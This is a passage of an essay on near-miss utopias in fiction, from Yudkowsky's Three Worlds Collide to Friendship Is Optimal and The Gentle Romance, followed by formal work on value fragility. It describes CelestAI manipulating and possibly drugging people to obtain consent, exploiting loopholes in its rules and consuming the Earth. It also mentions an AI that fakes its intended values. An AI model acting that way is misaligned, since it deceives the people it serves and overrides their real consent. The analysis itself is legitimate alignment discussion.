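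The way the change came about may be what matters, since Yudkowsky also wants the future to inherit the standards by which people revise their morals. Akon's ancestors revised their own law, whereas the Lady 3rd would revise people from outside. This difference is real, but it would have been little comfort to the Confessor's generation, who never agreed to the new law and had to watch their children adopt it. One reader also thought a society that had already let people impose their idea of fun on each other had little standing to complain when aliens did it more gently.

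### What readers had to guess

In *Three Worlds Decide*, the next chapter, the crew discover that they have a weapon. The Ship's Engineer has compared Babyeater physics with human physics and found one constant that differs by ten orders of magnitude. The Babyeaters' figure is right, and human physicists had published a false one to hide that any ship with a medium-sized stardrive can make a star explode. Ships travel between stars along "starlines", and a star's starlines vanish when it explodes.

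The Lord Pilot wants to wait until the Superhappies have left and then blow up the star in the system where the three species met. This would kill only the crew and stop the Superhappies from reaching humanity. Akon points out that the Superhappies couldn't reach the Babyeaters either, so the Babyeaters' children would go on dying indefinitely. He asks whether the human race is worth that, then tells the Lady 3rd that he is inclined to accept her offer. As the crew prepare to go home, the Lord Pilot lunges forward. The Confessor draws a stunner, which he may use only on someone who has lost their sanity, and swings his arm at a target Yudkowsky doesn't name.

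Yudkowsky had written two endings. In the first, the Confessor stuns the Lord Pilot. He kept the second secret and announced that it would become the "True Ending" only if someone suggested it in the comments before he posted the first one the next day. Readers would get to read both either way. Guessing the secret ending was a puzzle rather than a vote, so a reader could suggest it without thinking it was right. The labels come from visual novels, text-heavy video games that often have two endings, named according to which is sadder. He called the first one the "Normal Ending", which suggests that he thought it was sadder.

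Readers proposed many ways out:

- Threaten to destroy the star, and so keep the Superhappies from the Babyeaters, unless they leave humanity alone. Another reader thought it would be crazy to try this with a single ship that had no contact with the rest of humanity.
- Wait a week for the Superhappy fleet to pass through to the Babyeaters, and then destroy the star behind it. This would save the children at the cost of only the crew, but it relies on the Superhappies not noticing. One reader warned against assuming any limit to what such an advanced species could do.
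- Blow up Earth's own sun, which would split humanity into fragments, so that some of them might survive.
- Go back one jump and destroy Huygens, the star of the human colony from which the ship set out.

The last of these was the answer. It keeps the Superhappies out of human space but leaves their route to the Babyeaters open, so they can still rescue the children. The reader who explained this most fully assumed that Huygens had few inhabitants and could be evacuated or treated as expendable. Even then, the reader was unsure about doing it and said the choice depended on how many people lived there, which Yudkowsky had not yet revealed.

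### The surrender and the supernova

In the Normal Ending of *Three Worlds Collide*, Akon is on a balcony on Earth a few weeks later, waiting for the Superhappies. A quarter of his crew killed themselves when they learned the terms, and he thinks the proportion on Earth is probably larger. The government won't publish the figures. Many parents have killed their children too, although the children would have been less afraid of a world without pain. Nobody has told the Superhappies, who would have tried to stop it.

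The aliens have kept their side of the bargain. Their ships, once hideous, are now shimmering crystal that both humans and Babyeaters would find beautiful. The crowd doesn't panic, and the strong comfort the weak. Akon steps into a capsule, pinches his arm to feel pain one last time, and cries. The last sentence is "And he lived happily ever after."

In the True Ending, the Confessor stuns Akon. He admits that Akon was sane, but Akon was also honest and would have kept his word. The Confessor takes command, although he has told Akon that he himself can never be allowed to make decisions for humankind. He says he isn't steering humanity's future, "just stepping in front of a bullet". A crew member calls him "kiritsugu", the Lady 3rd's title.

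The ship returns to Huygens and warns everyone that the route to Earth will close in three hours and 41 minutes. The colony's president says this is too little time to evacuate even a tenth of the planet's children. With eight hours, she could bring in ships from Earth and save everyone. She demands nine hours and threatens to destroy the ship, and her own Confessor then stuns her. The star explodes, killing fifteen billion people, including the crew and the children in ships that left a moment too late. The Lord Pilot ends the ship's final report by shouting, "To live, and occasionally be unhappy!"

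### How much would humanity have to lose?

According to All The Tropes, one of the most common reactions to the novella is surprise that the Normal Ending isn't the better one. Akon makes much the same case to his crew, saying that the Superhappies will make people less than human, "but not all that much less than human", because humans will still have art, stories and love. He adds that he has gone for hours without pain himself, and that on the whole it wasn't that bad.

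Anyone who rejects this has to explain why art, stories and love would not be enough. They might argue that these things depend on what the Superhappies would remove. Yudkowsky argued in *Serious Stories* that fiction needs pain, and perhaps people who can't have their hearts broken also love less deeply. One reader would have accepted the offer only if the Superhappies could guarantee that removing pain wouldn't damage the rest of human development. The novella leaves this unresolved because the Normal Ending stops just before Akon changes, and readers never meet an altered human.

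A simple model shows how large the loss would have to be for destroying Huygens to be the better choice. Suppose N people matter to the decision, D of them die at Huygens, and the Superhappies' changes would remove a share L of each life's value. Accepting the changes leaves a total value of N(1 − L). Destroying Huygens leaves N − D people. If s is the chance that the Superhappies never get through, and they change everyone if they do, the expected value is (N − D)(1 − (1 − s)L). Destroying Huygens therefore has the higher expected value when L is greater than D / (sN + (1 − s)D).

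D is 15 billion. If there are 300 billion people alive, and future generations would bring the total to 30 trillion, the smallest loss that would justify destroying Huygens is:

| Chance that the Superhappies never get through | Counting only people alive now | Counting future generations too |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 5% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 2 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 0.5% |

If only living people count, destroying Huygens is justified only if the loss is large, and Akon's "not all that much less" might well be too small a loss. Even a tiny loss is enough if future generations count too. Someone who thinks human value is quite robust could therefore still destroy Huygens, as long as they care enough about the distant future. So the True Ending depends less on the fragility claim than it seems to. But it still requires the changes to be a loss, which the readers who wanted to join the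 Superhappies would deny.

Yudkowsky cares about the future on this scale. In *Transcription of Eliezer's January 2010 video Q&A*, he says that an intergalactic civilization depends on what people do now, and that nobody thinking rationally could justify trading any part of it for something they might enjoy today. He is answering a question about careers and art rather than killing, and he adds that he can't live that way himself.

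### Would the Superhappies stay away?

Several readers doubted that destroying one star would keep the Superhappies out for long. There might be an undiscovered route, or the Superhappies might learn to travel without starlines. The three species met only because a nova had made every starline connected to it flare up, and another nova could bring them together again.

The Superhappies could also search quickly. Their ship grows by 2 percent an hour while it feeds on the nova's debris, fast enough to split in two every 35 hours. At that rate, one ship would become a billion in about six weeks. They probably couldn't keep this up away from the nova, and opening new starlines takes a lot of resources. The network is also enormous, with more than a billion starlines leading away from Earth's sun alone. But they would have a long time to search it. The figures in the last column of the table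 are valid only if humanity stays hidden for as long as the future generations being counted, and a delay of a few centuries would protect only a small part of that future.

The crew's haste is harder to defend than the plan. Waiting for a full evacuation would have saved nearly everyone at Huygens. If only the 300 billion living people count, and the Superhappies' changes would destroy half the value of their lives, the extra hours are worth the risk unless the chance of the Superhappies arriving in that time is above 10 percent. Counting future generations lowers that threshold to 0.1 percent. The crew's fear is reasonable, since in the Normal Ending a Superhappy ship follows close behind them. But nobody tries to estimate the chance. The president's Confessor says only that any increase in it would endanger the whole species.

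### Deaths and promises

Many people thought no calculation could justify the True Ending. One reader called it a horrific gamble of the kind supervillains make, and didn't think the crew's willingness to die made it any better. Another believed the human condition was worth practically any number of lives, but had woken up screaming, apparently from a dream about the story.

The Normal Ending isn't peaceful either. If a quarter of all humans killed themselves, as a quarter of the crew did, more people would die than at Huygens unless the species numbered under 60 billion. Most of the adults who died would have chosen to, unlike the people of Huygens or the children killed by their parents. The government could also have told the Superhappies, who might have prevented many of these deaths.

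Akon accepts the offer mainly because the Superhappies have bargained fairly. He compares the situation to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. In the True Ending, humanity benefits from his honesty and then breaks his word. Some readers thought the Superhappies had lost any right to honest treatment when they destroyed the Babyeater ship. The humans also could not really refuse the offer, and few people would feel bound by a promise made under those conditions. However, the fifteen billion people at Huygens had not made any promises or threatened anyone.

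Yudkowsky gives the crew nine minutes to think about this before the blast reaches them. The Confessor tells them that at seventeen he raped and murdered a girl, and enjoyed it. He had earlier told Akon that nobody could understand the old fear of rape without "personal experience"; his own was as a rapist. He thinks that saving humanity may finally make up for his crime. When the Engineer points out that they have just killed fifteen billion people, the Confessor replies that this is the amusing part. He compares the crew to the officer who dropped the Hiroshima bomb, who could press a button but could never have cut seventy thousand throats. Asked whether they did the wrong thing, he says that believing you are right is all it takes, whether or not you are.

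The Engineer's home was Huygens, and he is so distressed that he wishes the explosion would come sooner. The Lady Sensory suggests that he ask the Confessor to stun him, so that he never wakes up. He refuses because "if hurting is that much of a crime, then the Superhappies are right."

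## Later stories built the same way

In both of Yudkowsky's 2009 stories, a stronger party imposes a change and somebody refuses it. Stephen Grass wants his wife back, and the Lord Pilot says no to the Lady 3rd. Readers may therefore dislike those futures largely because they are forced on people. Three later works use a similar design but remove the force, or at least open force. In *Friendship Is Optimal*, an AI has to get people's permission before it changes them. The parables in Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* don't require readers to judge a future at all. In *The Gentle Romance*, one man enters a very strange future by himself, one step at a time, and is glad of every step.

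### An AI that needs permission

*Friendship Is Optimal*, a novella from late 2012 by a writer who uses the name Iceman, borrows the setting of the cartoon *My Little Pony*. Iceman introduced it on LessWrong as a story about an optimizer, a machine that pushes the world toward whatever scores best on its goal.

In *Friendship is Optimal*, as summarized on the fan wiki TV Tropes, the toy company Hasbro hires a studio to make an online game set in Equestria, the cartoon's country of talking ponies. Hanna, who runs the studio, is also one of the world's leading AI researchers. She builds an AI, CelestAI, to play the ponies' ruler, and its only drive is to satisfy people's values through friendship and ponies. CelestAI then invents a way to move human minds into the game permanently, which destroys the body. Most people go. The human species outside the game dies out a few decades later, and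 CelestAI starts turning the Earth, and then the rest of the universe, into hardware for running Equestria.

Hanna's goal is much better than "make people happy". A lonely young man called David arrives in Equestria as a unicorn with no idea how to use his horn. CelestAI could have given him the skill along with his new body, but according to TV Tropes, he valued learning it from scratch. CelestAI finds out what each person values by examining their brain, so Hanna never has to write it all down. That deals with much of the problem of complexity, because a short goal can refer to values that would take a long time to describe. The trouble comes from the few things she has to write by hand, including the words about friendship and ponies, the definition of a human being and the rule about consent.

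Under the consent rule, CelestAI may not upload people or alter their minds until they have agreed in speech or writing, and it may not coerce them. The maker in "Failed Utopia #4-2" left a rule like this out of his 107 precautions, and it would have kept Stephen on Earth.

CelestAI obeys the wording of its rules. Lars, a colleague of Hanna's who cares about money and thinks ponies are for girls, visits a centre where people can try the game and gets drunk on one virtual beer. TV Tropes suggests that CelestAI may have put real alcohol into his blood. He agrees to upload, and his agreement counts because the rule requires only that he say the right words, even if he is drunk or doesn't understand them. CelestAI plays on David's loneliness, telling him that women prefer "bad boys" and that everyone has lied to him about it. When Lars protests that arranging events until people give in is coercion,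 CelestAI replies that it isn't under the definition it has.

The rule about altering minds works the same way. Lars spends a miserable first month as a pony, then learns that CelestAI could have changed him to enjoy it, but that he would at first have refused. He asks why it didn't arrange things so that he would come to want the change. CelestAI stares at him, and he realises that it used the month to do that.

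Hanna could have written a stricter rule that required a person to be sober and well informed. This would have protected Lars at the centre, but it would not have stopped the ordinary world from getting worse as people left it, which is another pressure in the story. Those who do necessary but unpleasant jobs go to Equestria, and Lars finds that his fortune buys less and less.

An example with invented numbers shows how far this could go. Suppose people's ratings of life in Equestria are spread evenly from 1 to 12, and everyone rates ordinary life at 10 while nobody has left. The value of ordinary life then falls in proportion to the share of people who leave. At first only those who rate Equestria above 10 go, about 18 percent. That lowers the value of ordinary life to 8.2, so everyone who rates Equestria between 8.2 and 10 goes too, bringing the total to about 35 percent. This continues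 until everyone has left. Nobody was deceived or forced, yet about 82 percent of these people would have preferred that nobody leave.

So consent can fail as a safeguard even when each person's consent is sound. People can choose between leaving and staying, but they have no say over how other people's departures change what staying is like. An AI that wants the planet empty needs only to persuade the first few people to leave, then wait as staying becomes less appealing to the rest.

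### Why so many readers would go

People in Equestria don't age or get sick. They can still be unhappy, and CelestAI will let someone die if it is convinced that dying would satisfy their values. Each person lives in a "shard", a private region built around what they want. David's has about twenty mares for every stallion, and Lars's has close to a hundred.

The other inhabitants of a shard are mostly CelestAI's creations. Butterscotch, the pony David loves, starts as a character in the game. After he uploads, CelestAI gives her a mind of her own and edits some of her past, including the constant bullying he had once defended her from. She has much in common with Stephen's verthandi, but David welcomes her. James, David's friend from Earth, runs a coffee shop that connects to David's shard only now and then. *Varieties of Doom*, an essay that calls the novella "quasi-utopian", describes a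 use for companions made by CelestAI. Next to a machine that does everything better and more kindly than any human, people might be overcome by feelings of inferiority and have nobody willing to put up with them. Friends designed to suit them solve that problem, but have no choice about being suitable.

The story barely shows a much larger loss. CelestAI cares about whatever fits Hanna's definition of a human. It takes in one alien species that fits, though most people would not call its members human. It breaks up species that don't fit for raw material, and the consent rule does not protect them.

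According to TV Tropes, some readers had to be told that the story is cosmic horror and not wish-fulfilment. Others liked Equestria without missing this point. In the comments on *A tentative dialogue with a friendly boxed super AGI*, a LessWrong post, one reader says the story looked like a utopia because a lot of value survived and a lot of people seemed satisfied. This reader would choose Equestria over the present world but doesn't consider it the best possible world, and recommends dropping the words "utopia" and "dystopia" from the discussion. Another LessWrong reader could "live with CelestAI" and doubted that the most likely outcome of building AI would be as good.

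This repeats the argument over "Failed Utopia #4-2", including the confusion about what to compare the future with. Iceman makes that question harder to avoid by putting worse AIs in the background. One that Hanna made for an earlier game showed signs of wanting to take over the world before the studio switched it off. Another, made by a depressed programmer, was about to release a disease that would pull every face into a sort of smile, but CelestAI stopped it. The story hints that Hanna knew roughly what her own AI would do and thought it the best outcome available. A post called *Friendship is Optimal*, on the forum for the Eldraeverse science fiction setting, argues that people who build minds without checking their values should expect far worse, and that the humans of the novella were absurdly lucky to survive as recognisable descendants of themselves and get what they value. The post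 still favours tighter consent rules and some ethical constraints.

A paperclip maximizer would also have dismantled the aliens, so Equestria is still better than the paperclips by the value of all the lives inside it. It looks terrible only in comparison with a future where the aliens were left alone, which readers have to imagine for themselves, as readers of Yudkowsky's story did.

The kind of judgement the reader has to make has changed since 2009. Nearly 90 percent of humanity wants the AI in "Failed Utopia #4-2" dead, and a reader can simply side with them. In Equestria almost nobody objects any longer, so a reader who thinks the place is a disaster has to disagree with the people who live there, and has to base the case on how CelestAI got their agreement or on what it did to strangers. One LessWrong reader thought the ponies were useful here because they are odd enough to be somebody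 else's wish-fulfilment. A reader who would never want to be a pony can watch other people come to want it, and is less likely to be swept along, though many readers were anyway.

### Stones in a nest

Yudkowsky returned to very short fiction in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), written with Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The book argues that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and its chapters open with parables. One treats life on Earth as a game among gods, in which our ancestors look feeble beside animals with claws. This parable introduces the argument that intelligence gave humans their power over the rest of nature.

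The parable closest to the earlier fiction is about birdlike aliens who care how many stones are in a nest. Some numbers feel right to them and others wrong, and a human reader can see that the right ones are prime. Two of the aliens discuss whether intelligent beings on other worlds would feel the same, and one suspects that most such beings wouldn't care about the number of stones at all.

This story resembles "Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps", but its nest-builders are arguing about how common their values are. To them a correct nest is simply a good thing, and it takes some effort for one of them to see that a mind with a different history would have no reason to want it. The chapter then asks readers to make the same effort about their own values. An AI would end up with its own preferences, probably strange ones, and very few strange preferences are best satisfied by a world full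 of happy, free people.

The parable makes that first step feel natural. It uses stones instead of a vomiting husband or a screaming child, and readers have no stake in how many stones there should be. They can follow the reasoning without being partly swayed by revulsion, which was a difficulty with the Babyeaters.

But the conclusion depends on the parable's assumption that the two kinds of mind are unconnected. The birds have never met the beings they are speculating about, whereas present-day AI systems learn from an enormous quantity of human writing. In a fairer parable, the birds would bring up the strangers themselves and teach them from books about nests. The strangers might then care about correct nests, or they might only learn to talk as if they did. The book needs a separate argument for this case, and it uses human evolution. In an online discussion, one defender of the book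 used the same example to separate knowing what your maker was selecting for from wanting it. People know that evolution built them to leave as many surviving children as possible, the defender said, but almost none of them organise their lives around doing so.

An analogy gave that reader a quick way to explain a distinction that many people find hard to grasp. Others in the discussion thought the argument assumed what it needed to show. One pointed out that the book seems to treat an AI as a single thing with a fixed purpose, an assumption that needs justifying. Another answered that most minds aren't aimed at anything in particular, just as most scrap iron isn't magnetised as strongly as it could be. Someone also complained that people from Yudkowsky's institute tend to answer every objection by saying they have already had the argument and won it.

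The scrap-iron objection applies to the nest parable with some force. The aliens have one strong, clear preference, which a human can state in two words. This makes the story tidy, but it makes the aliens a poor model of a mind with many weak and conflicting wants, some of which might well include people. The parable illustrates well how a value can seem obvious to those who hold it and arbitrary to outsiders, but anyone who offers it as evidence about what an AI will want still needs a separate argument.

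### Can every step be right and the whole journey wrong?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, published *The Gentle Romance* in January 2025. He names an earlier story, *The Gentle Seduction*, as one of his inspirations. Nothing goes wrong in Ngo's story, at least on the surface.

An isolated young programmer buys augmented reality glasses but leaves their AI assistant off because he hates the idea of something watching and judging him. He eventually turns it on because the lesser AIs in his apps annoy him. The assistant cheerfully tells him that he will one day live in virtual worlds and no longer identify with his body. He bets that such a being would be disgusted by how primitive people once were, and it answers, "You'll look back and love your current self."

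The changes then come one at a time, and each has a reason:

- He learns to read a language of coloured shapes, after a friend he is attracted to outpaces him in conversation with it.
- Work moves too fast for him to think, so he gets an AI that predicts what he would conclude after longer reflection. He calls it his meta-self.
- The meta-self sometimes sounds alien, so he buys a brain scanner that lets it work from his own thoughts.
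- He worries about shutting down the partial copies of his mind that now do much of his thinking, and has an implant put in so that he can keep their memories.
- His biological brain becomes the slowest part of him. He and his wife, Elena, let their bodies die and go on living as software.

The two then merge into one person, for whom Ngo uses the pronoun "ze". Ze has three children, joins a group mind, and takes part in its debate over whether to settle other stars.

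No AI in the story has a stated goal, and it's hard to point to a missing value. The man becomes kinder to himself, makes friends and falls in love. Privacy and the body are gone, and eventually so is most of the boundary between one person and another. Whether losing that boundary is bad depends on what love was for. In *Interpersonal Entanglement*, Yudkowsky valued romance because it ties people to another mind with its own wishes. Elena and her husband pursue that tie until there is no other mind left to be tied to. This could fulfill the value or end it, and I doubt that anyone alive today is well placed to say which.

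 The people inside the story have no doubts.

Their approval doesn't settle the matter, because a person can approve of every step and still end up with something they would have turned down at the start. Suppose someone cares equally about closeness to others and independence, and begins with 10 units of each. Each step trades independence for closeness at a worse rate than the last, and afterward the person cares a little less about independence.

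| Step | Closeness | Independence | Weight on independence at the time | Change by the standards of the time | Change by the first standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | −1 | 50% | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 | +2 | −2.5 | 40% | +0.2 | −0.25 |
| 3 | +2 | −4 | 30% | +0.2 | −1 |

Each step looks like an improvement to the person who takes it, but by the original standards the score has dropped from 10 to 9.25. If the weight on independence then falls to 20 percent, the person at the end scores the result at 13.3 and is delighted. The loss is small here, but more steps on similar terms would make it larger, and nobody along the way would notice. So a future that people endorse at each step can still be a near miss by the standards they began with.

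Those standards may have been wrong. The young man's wish to be left alone came largely from shame and a fear of rejection, and few readers will be sorry to see it go. A later change is harder to judge. Ze at first resists the group mind because part of zir has always wanted to be exceptional, then decides that ze really wanted to belong. That might be an insight, but ze would also say this if the wish to be exceptional had faded.

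The meta-self makes it harder to tell the two apart. It is supposed to report what he would think on reflection, which is close to Yudkowsky's test for moral disagreements, but it also changes him. When he records only gentle messages for a few days, its predictions become gentler, and then he finds it easier to be gentle himself. The effect is good in this case, but a prediction that helps bring itself about is weak evidence that he would have changed that way without it. The same is true of the assistant's promise that he would love his former self.

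Ngo does give his characters protections that CelestAI's customers lack. The implant makes its owner check every edit two or three times. Billions of people keep their bodies, or upload and stay separate, and nothing suggests their lives are worse for it. When the group mind can't agree about the stars, it splits itself up so that each member can decide alone. The man, alone in his own head for the first time in decades, wonders how he ever bore it and chooses to go.

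This is a real test, and more than anyone in Equestria gets. But the man who takes it has spent decades inside other minds, and he misses them. Asking the programmer with the new glasses would help show whether the whole journey was a good one. The technology may allow this, since ze ran zir mind backwards as far as infancy to have children. In that first argument with his assistant, the programmer granted that his future self might be recognisable, "but not in the ways that any of us want today."

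## What the stories assume about how value adds up

In the invented scores for Ngo's programmer, closeness rose from 10 to 16 and independence fell from 10 to 2.5, so the average fell only from 10 to 9.25. But closeness may be worth little to someone with no independence. One way to account for that is to multiply the two scores and take the square root, which gives a drop from 10 to 6.3. Changing the rule for combining the scores therefore raises the loss from 7.5 percent to 37 percent for the same life.

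The fragility claim needs a rule like the second one, or something else with the same effect. Yudkowsky's 2009 stories show futures in which one missing thing seems to spoil the rest, but no character argues that value works that way. The table shows how much value remains in a future with ten equally important parts when something goes wrong.

| What goes wrong | Worth left if the parts add | Worth left if the parts multiply |
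|---|---|---|
| One part disappears | 90% | 0% |
| One part falls by half | 95% | 50% |
| Every part falls by a tenth | 90% | 35% |

Some of the things people care about seem to multiply the value of the rest, while others seem only to add to it. Consciousness looks like a multiplier, since discoveries seem worthless if nobody exists to enjoy them, however many there are. Humour seems more additive. A world without jokes would be poorer, but its friendships would still be worth having. Yudkowsky claims only that some omissions are fatal, which fits a mixture of the two rules, but it is hard to know which values are the multipliers.

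### A measured good and an unmeasured one

An AI with an incomplete goal may also take resources away from whatever the goal leaves out. Suppose someone has 10 units of resources to divide between two goods, x and y, and hands the job to an AI that measures only x. The AI puts all 10 units into x.

| How worth depends on the goods | Even split | Everything in x | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | 10 | 10 | None |
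| √x + √y | 4.47 | 3.16 | 29% |
| √(xy) | 5 | 0 | 100% |

In the first row, the goods are interchangeable, so ignoring one of them does no harm. In the second, their values still add up, but each extra unit of a good is worth less than the last. In the third, each good is worthless without the other.

The loss in the third row is total only because y falls to zero. If the AI cannot take the last unit of y, the score is √(9 × 1), or 3, which is 60 percent of the best possible score. Losing most of a multiplier can therefore do much less damage than losing all of it.

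### A theorem about incomplete goals

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proved a general result about this problem. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, but the AI's goal refers to only J of them (J < L). The person always prefers more of any attribute. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute far enough means lowering another, and each attribute has a floor. The AI pursues the same goal forever and eventually gets as close as possible to the highest score.

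Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the AI's goal will be at its minimum. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the AI could lower it slightly, use the freed resources for something in its goal, and score higher, so the world would not yet have settled.

The floor might be tolerable, but the second theorem gives conditions under which pursuing any incomplete goal eventually pushes utility to or below any chosen level, however low. For every such level, the set of possible states of the world that are at least that good for the person must be compact. This roughly means that going far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than the chosen level. A missing attribute must also have a low enough floor. The result then holds however the AI searches. If the set is not compact, an AI could pursue at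 least one incomplete goal without this result.

Value doesn't have to multiply for the theorem to apply. For example, it also applies if utility and resource use are both sums of separate terms, raising any attribute by one unit always takes at least some fixed amount of resources, and each attribute adds less and less utility per unit of resources as there is more of it. Suppose that y in the earlier example is people's health, that it can fall below zero, and that each unit below zero takes one point off the total. If the AI drives health down to −90 and uses the resources to raise x to 100, the total is √100 − 90, or −80. But if health cannot fall below −1, the total is √11 − 1, or about 2.3, still half the best possible score. So the damage depends on how bad the neglected attribute can get as well as on how the attributes combine.

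Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four amounts can total at most 100. Suppose the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. If the designers measure only revenue and engagement, the total first rises, to as much as 20 when all four amounts are 5. It then falls to 14.1 as the system drives diversity and well-being to zero, so people would have been better off stopping it partway. The total falls no further, because under this rule pushing an amount below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them. The unlimited losses in the theorem require an AI that can always gain by making the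 neglected attributes worse.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also considered two ways to avoid the result. The first is to have the AI keep every missing attribute unchanged, so that any gain on its goal is a real gain for the person. But it is hard to make an AI protect a long list of things that nobody has written down. The second is to let the person change the goal as the AI works. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because an AI that destroys a great deal for a tiny gain has to be switched off at once. If the AI wastes no resources, however, the person can set its goal to the attributes that matter most at the moment, let it make a small improvement, and then choose again. This works only if the AI changes the world slowly enough for people to react and does not interfere with changes to its goal.

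Later researchers have used the theorem as a reason to limit how hard an AI optimizes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), for example, groups it with other work on such limits. The theorem also formalizes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that a system whose goal depends on only some variables will often push the others to extremes. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes in *An even deeper atheism* (2024) that he thinks this remark falls well short of a formal argument for fragility, partly because it concerns values the goal ignores completely, not values it gets slightly wrong.

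### How narrow is the target?

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue for something close to the multiplying rule in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay in Forethought's *Better Futures* series. They score extinction at 0 and the best future humanity could feasibly reach at 1. A future scores 0.5 if it is as good as a coin toss between those two, and they call anything above that "mostly great". They ask how many futures would be mostly great if nobody made a serious effort to bring about whatever is best.

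Their test case is a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people who are wonderfully happy, free to do almost anything that harms nobody else, and at peace. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay, they admit that their intuitions strongly favour a guarantee of this future over a gamble with a 10 percent chance of the best future and a 90 percent chance of extinction. They conclude that those intuitions are mistaken.

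One of their arguments is that a single moral error can easily ruin an otherwise good society. People in slave societies often didn't see that slavery was wrong, and the suffering of farmed animals today may cancel out most of the gains in human well-being. Future people could make similar errors about how to treat digital minds, how large the population should be or what makes a life go well. If the value of the future is the product of many such factors, one very low factor makes the total low even when the average is high. For example, scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is 0.02.

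In a toy model, MacAskill and Moorhouse give a future five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and multiply them to get its value. The average value is about 0.03. A future better than 99.9 percent of the others scores 0.48, and only about 1.5 percent of futures are at least half as good as that. If the factors are averaged instead, a future at the same rank scores 0.87, and about 69 percent of futures are at least half as good. So few futures reach half the top score in the original model almost entirely because MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that the factors multiply.

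They support the assumption by comparing futures with lives. Someone whose life is going well except for severe depression may have a life closer in well-being to an ordinary one than to the best ones. This is good evidence that one serious problem can remove a disproportionate amount of a life's value. But such a life is rarely worth nothing, so the example is weaker evidence that one flaw could destroy nearly all of a future's value.

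A commenter on the summary pointed out that if value is the product of a very large number of factors, fixing one hardly helps, because many others will still be wrong. With a hundred factors at 0.5 each, the future achieves less than a billionth of a billionth of its potential, and perfecting one factor only doubles that. The reply was that this is true of a hundred factors but perhaps not of five, and that some actions could improve many factors at once. Near-miss stories avoid the problem because the author removes one thing and gets everything else right.

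In their other argument, MacAskill and Moorhouse go through different views of how value grows with resources and ask which ones make a mostly great future easy to reach. This argument doesn't depend on value being a product of several factors.

| How the view counts value | Is the target narrow? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Value grows in proportion to resources, without limit | Yes | People must use most of the 20 billion reachable galaxies, in close to the best possible way |
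| The value of the whole universe has an upper limit | Yes | Humanity's part is so small that the limit makes almost no difference to it |
| Humanity's contribution has a limit, with good and bad counted separately | Yes | A tiny amount of bad cancels much of the good |
| Humanity's contribution has a limit, with bad subtracted from good first | No | A modest amount of good can be enough, even with some bad |

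The third row is the most surprising. If a common-sense utopia around one star is halfway to the limit on good, an equally large amount of bad is halfway to the limit on bad. A civilization spread across ten billion trillion stars would contain that much bad if just one star system went wrong, and its score could then be no higher than about 0.5.

The fourth view is more forgiving, but it too has a strange consequence. Suppose a million galaxies of suffering exactly cancel out many more galaxies of happiness. Adding a common-sense utopia around one more star would then lift the whole from only as good as extinction to mostly great. A commenter proposed avoiding this by multiplying average well-being by a function of population that levels off. The response was that this does avoid the sudden jump, but could make early human extinction look very good.

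MacAskill and Moorhouse reject averaging a future's scores across views as a way to handle uncertainty about which view is correct. In one example, a common-sense utopia scores 0.8 on two views with limits on value and 0.0001 on one without, which averages 0.53, just enough to be mostly great. They object that averaging treats the gap between extinction and the best future as equally important on every view. Someone who used this method and then discovered that the reachable universe was a billion times larger than they had thought would have to give the unlimited view about a billionth of its previous weight.

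Their conclusion is weaker than Yudkowsky's claim that a future without human values would contain almost nothing of worth. A common-sense utopia scores close to zero on the first view in the table, but a hundred billion people live wonderful lives in it. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns against imagining a future with a tiny score as barren. He suggests that even our own world with all the harm removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible. People may also reach a narrow target by aiming at it. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 percent of what it might be. According to Forethought's follow-up essay, its arguments about agreement and compromise significantly changed his and Moorhouse's views.

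### Missing values and slightly wrong ones

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that Yudkowsky tests the wrong kind of error. His examples remove a value such as boredom altogether, but an AI that learns from a lot of data is more likely to get every value slightly wrong. She compares this with drawing a face, where a child working from memory might leave out the nose but image generators trained on photographs almost never do. She suspects that the worry about omissions made more sense in 2009, when people imagined writing out human values by hand.

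The two-good example supports her. Suppose an AI cares about both x and y, but gives x slightly too much weight and divides the resources 5.5 to 4.5 instead of equally. If the goods add, with worth √x + √y, this lowers the score by about 0.1 percent from the best possible. If they multiply, it lowers the score by 0.5 percent. Leaving y out completely lowered the score by 29 percent when the goods add and by 100 percent when they multiply. So even when values multiply, a small error in their weights can do little harm.

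But this example gives the AI only two things to adjust. Yudkowsky has also argued that if someone started making random changes to an exact description of worthwhile happiness, the value of what an AI built from it would fall rapidly. According to Carlsmith, the best formal support for this comes from a problem called extremal Goodhart. A slightly wrong measure of value may agree with the right one in every case people have met, but an AI that optimizes very hard will search far beyond those cases. The outcome that scores highest on the wrong measure may then score no better than a random one on the right measure. Carlsmith adds that someone still has to explain when and why the two measures diverge.

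This also weakens the comparison with faces. Image generators produce typical faces. Nobody asks them to search every possible image for the one that scores highest as a face, and that search might end in something no person would recognise as one. Grace's argument is therefore stronger for AI systems that behave as people typically would than for those that search for the highest possible score.

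Grace names two ways training could fail. Training uses a limited number of examples, so the AI's values will never match the intended ones perfectly. It might also produce an AI that only pretends to have the intended values while it pursues others, which could be very far from human values. If the AI isn't pretending, she expects the difference to be small, and she says she cannot describe a slight change to human values that would be catastrophic. In a point-by-point reply, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argued that her objections either had already been answered or did not apply to a slightly different version of the case for AI risk. They thought the alignment techniques of the time were probably not enough to prevent a catastrophe.

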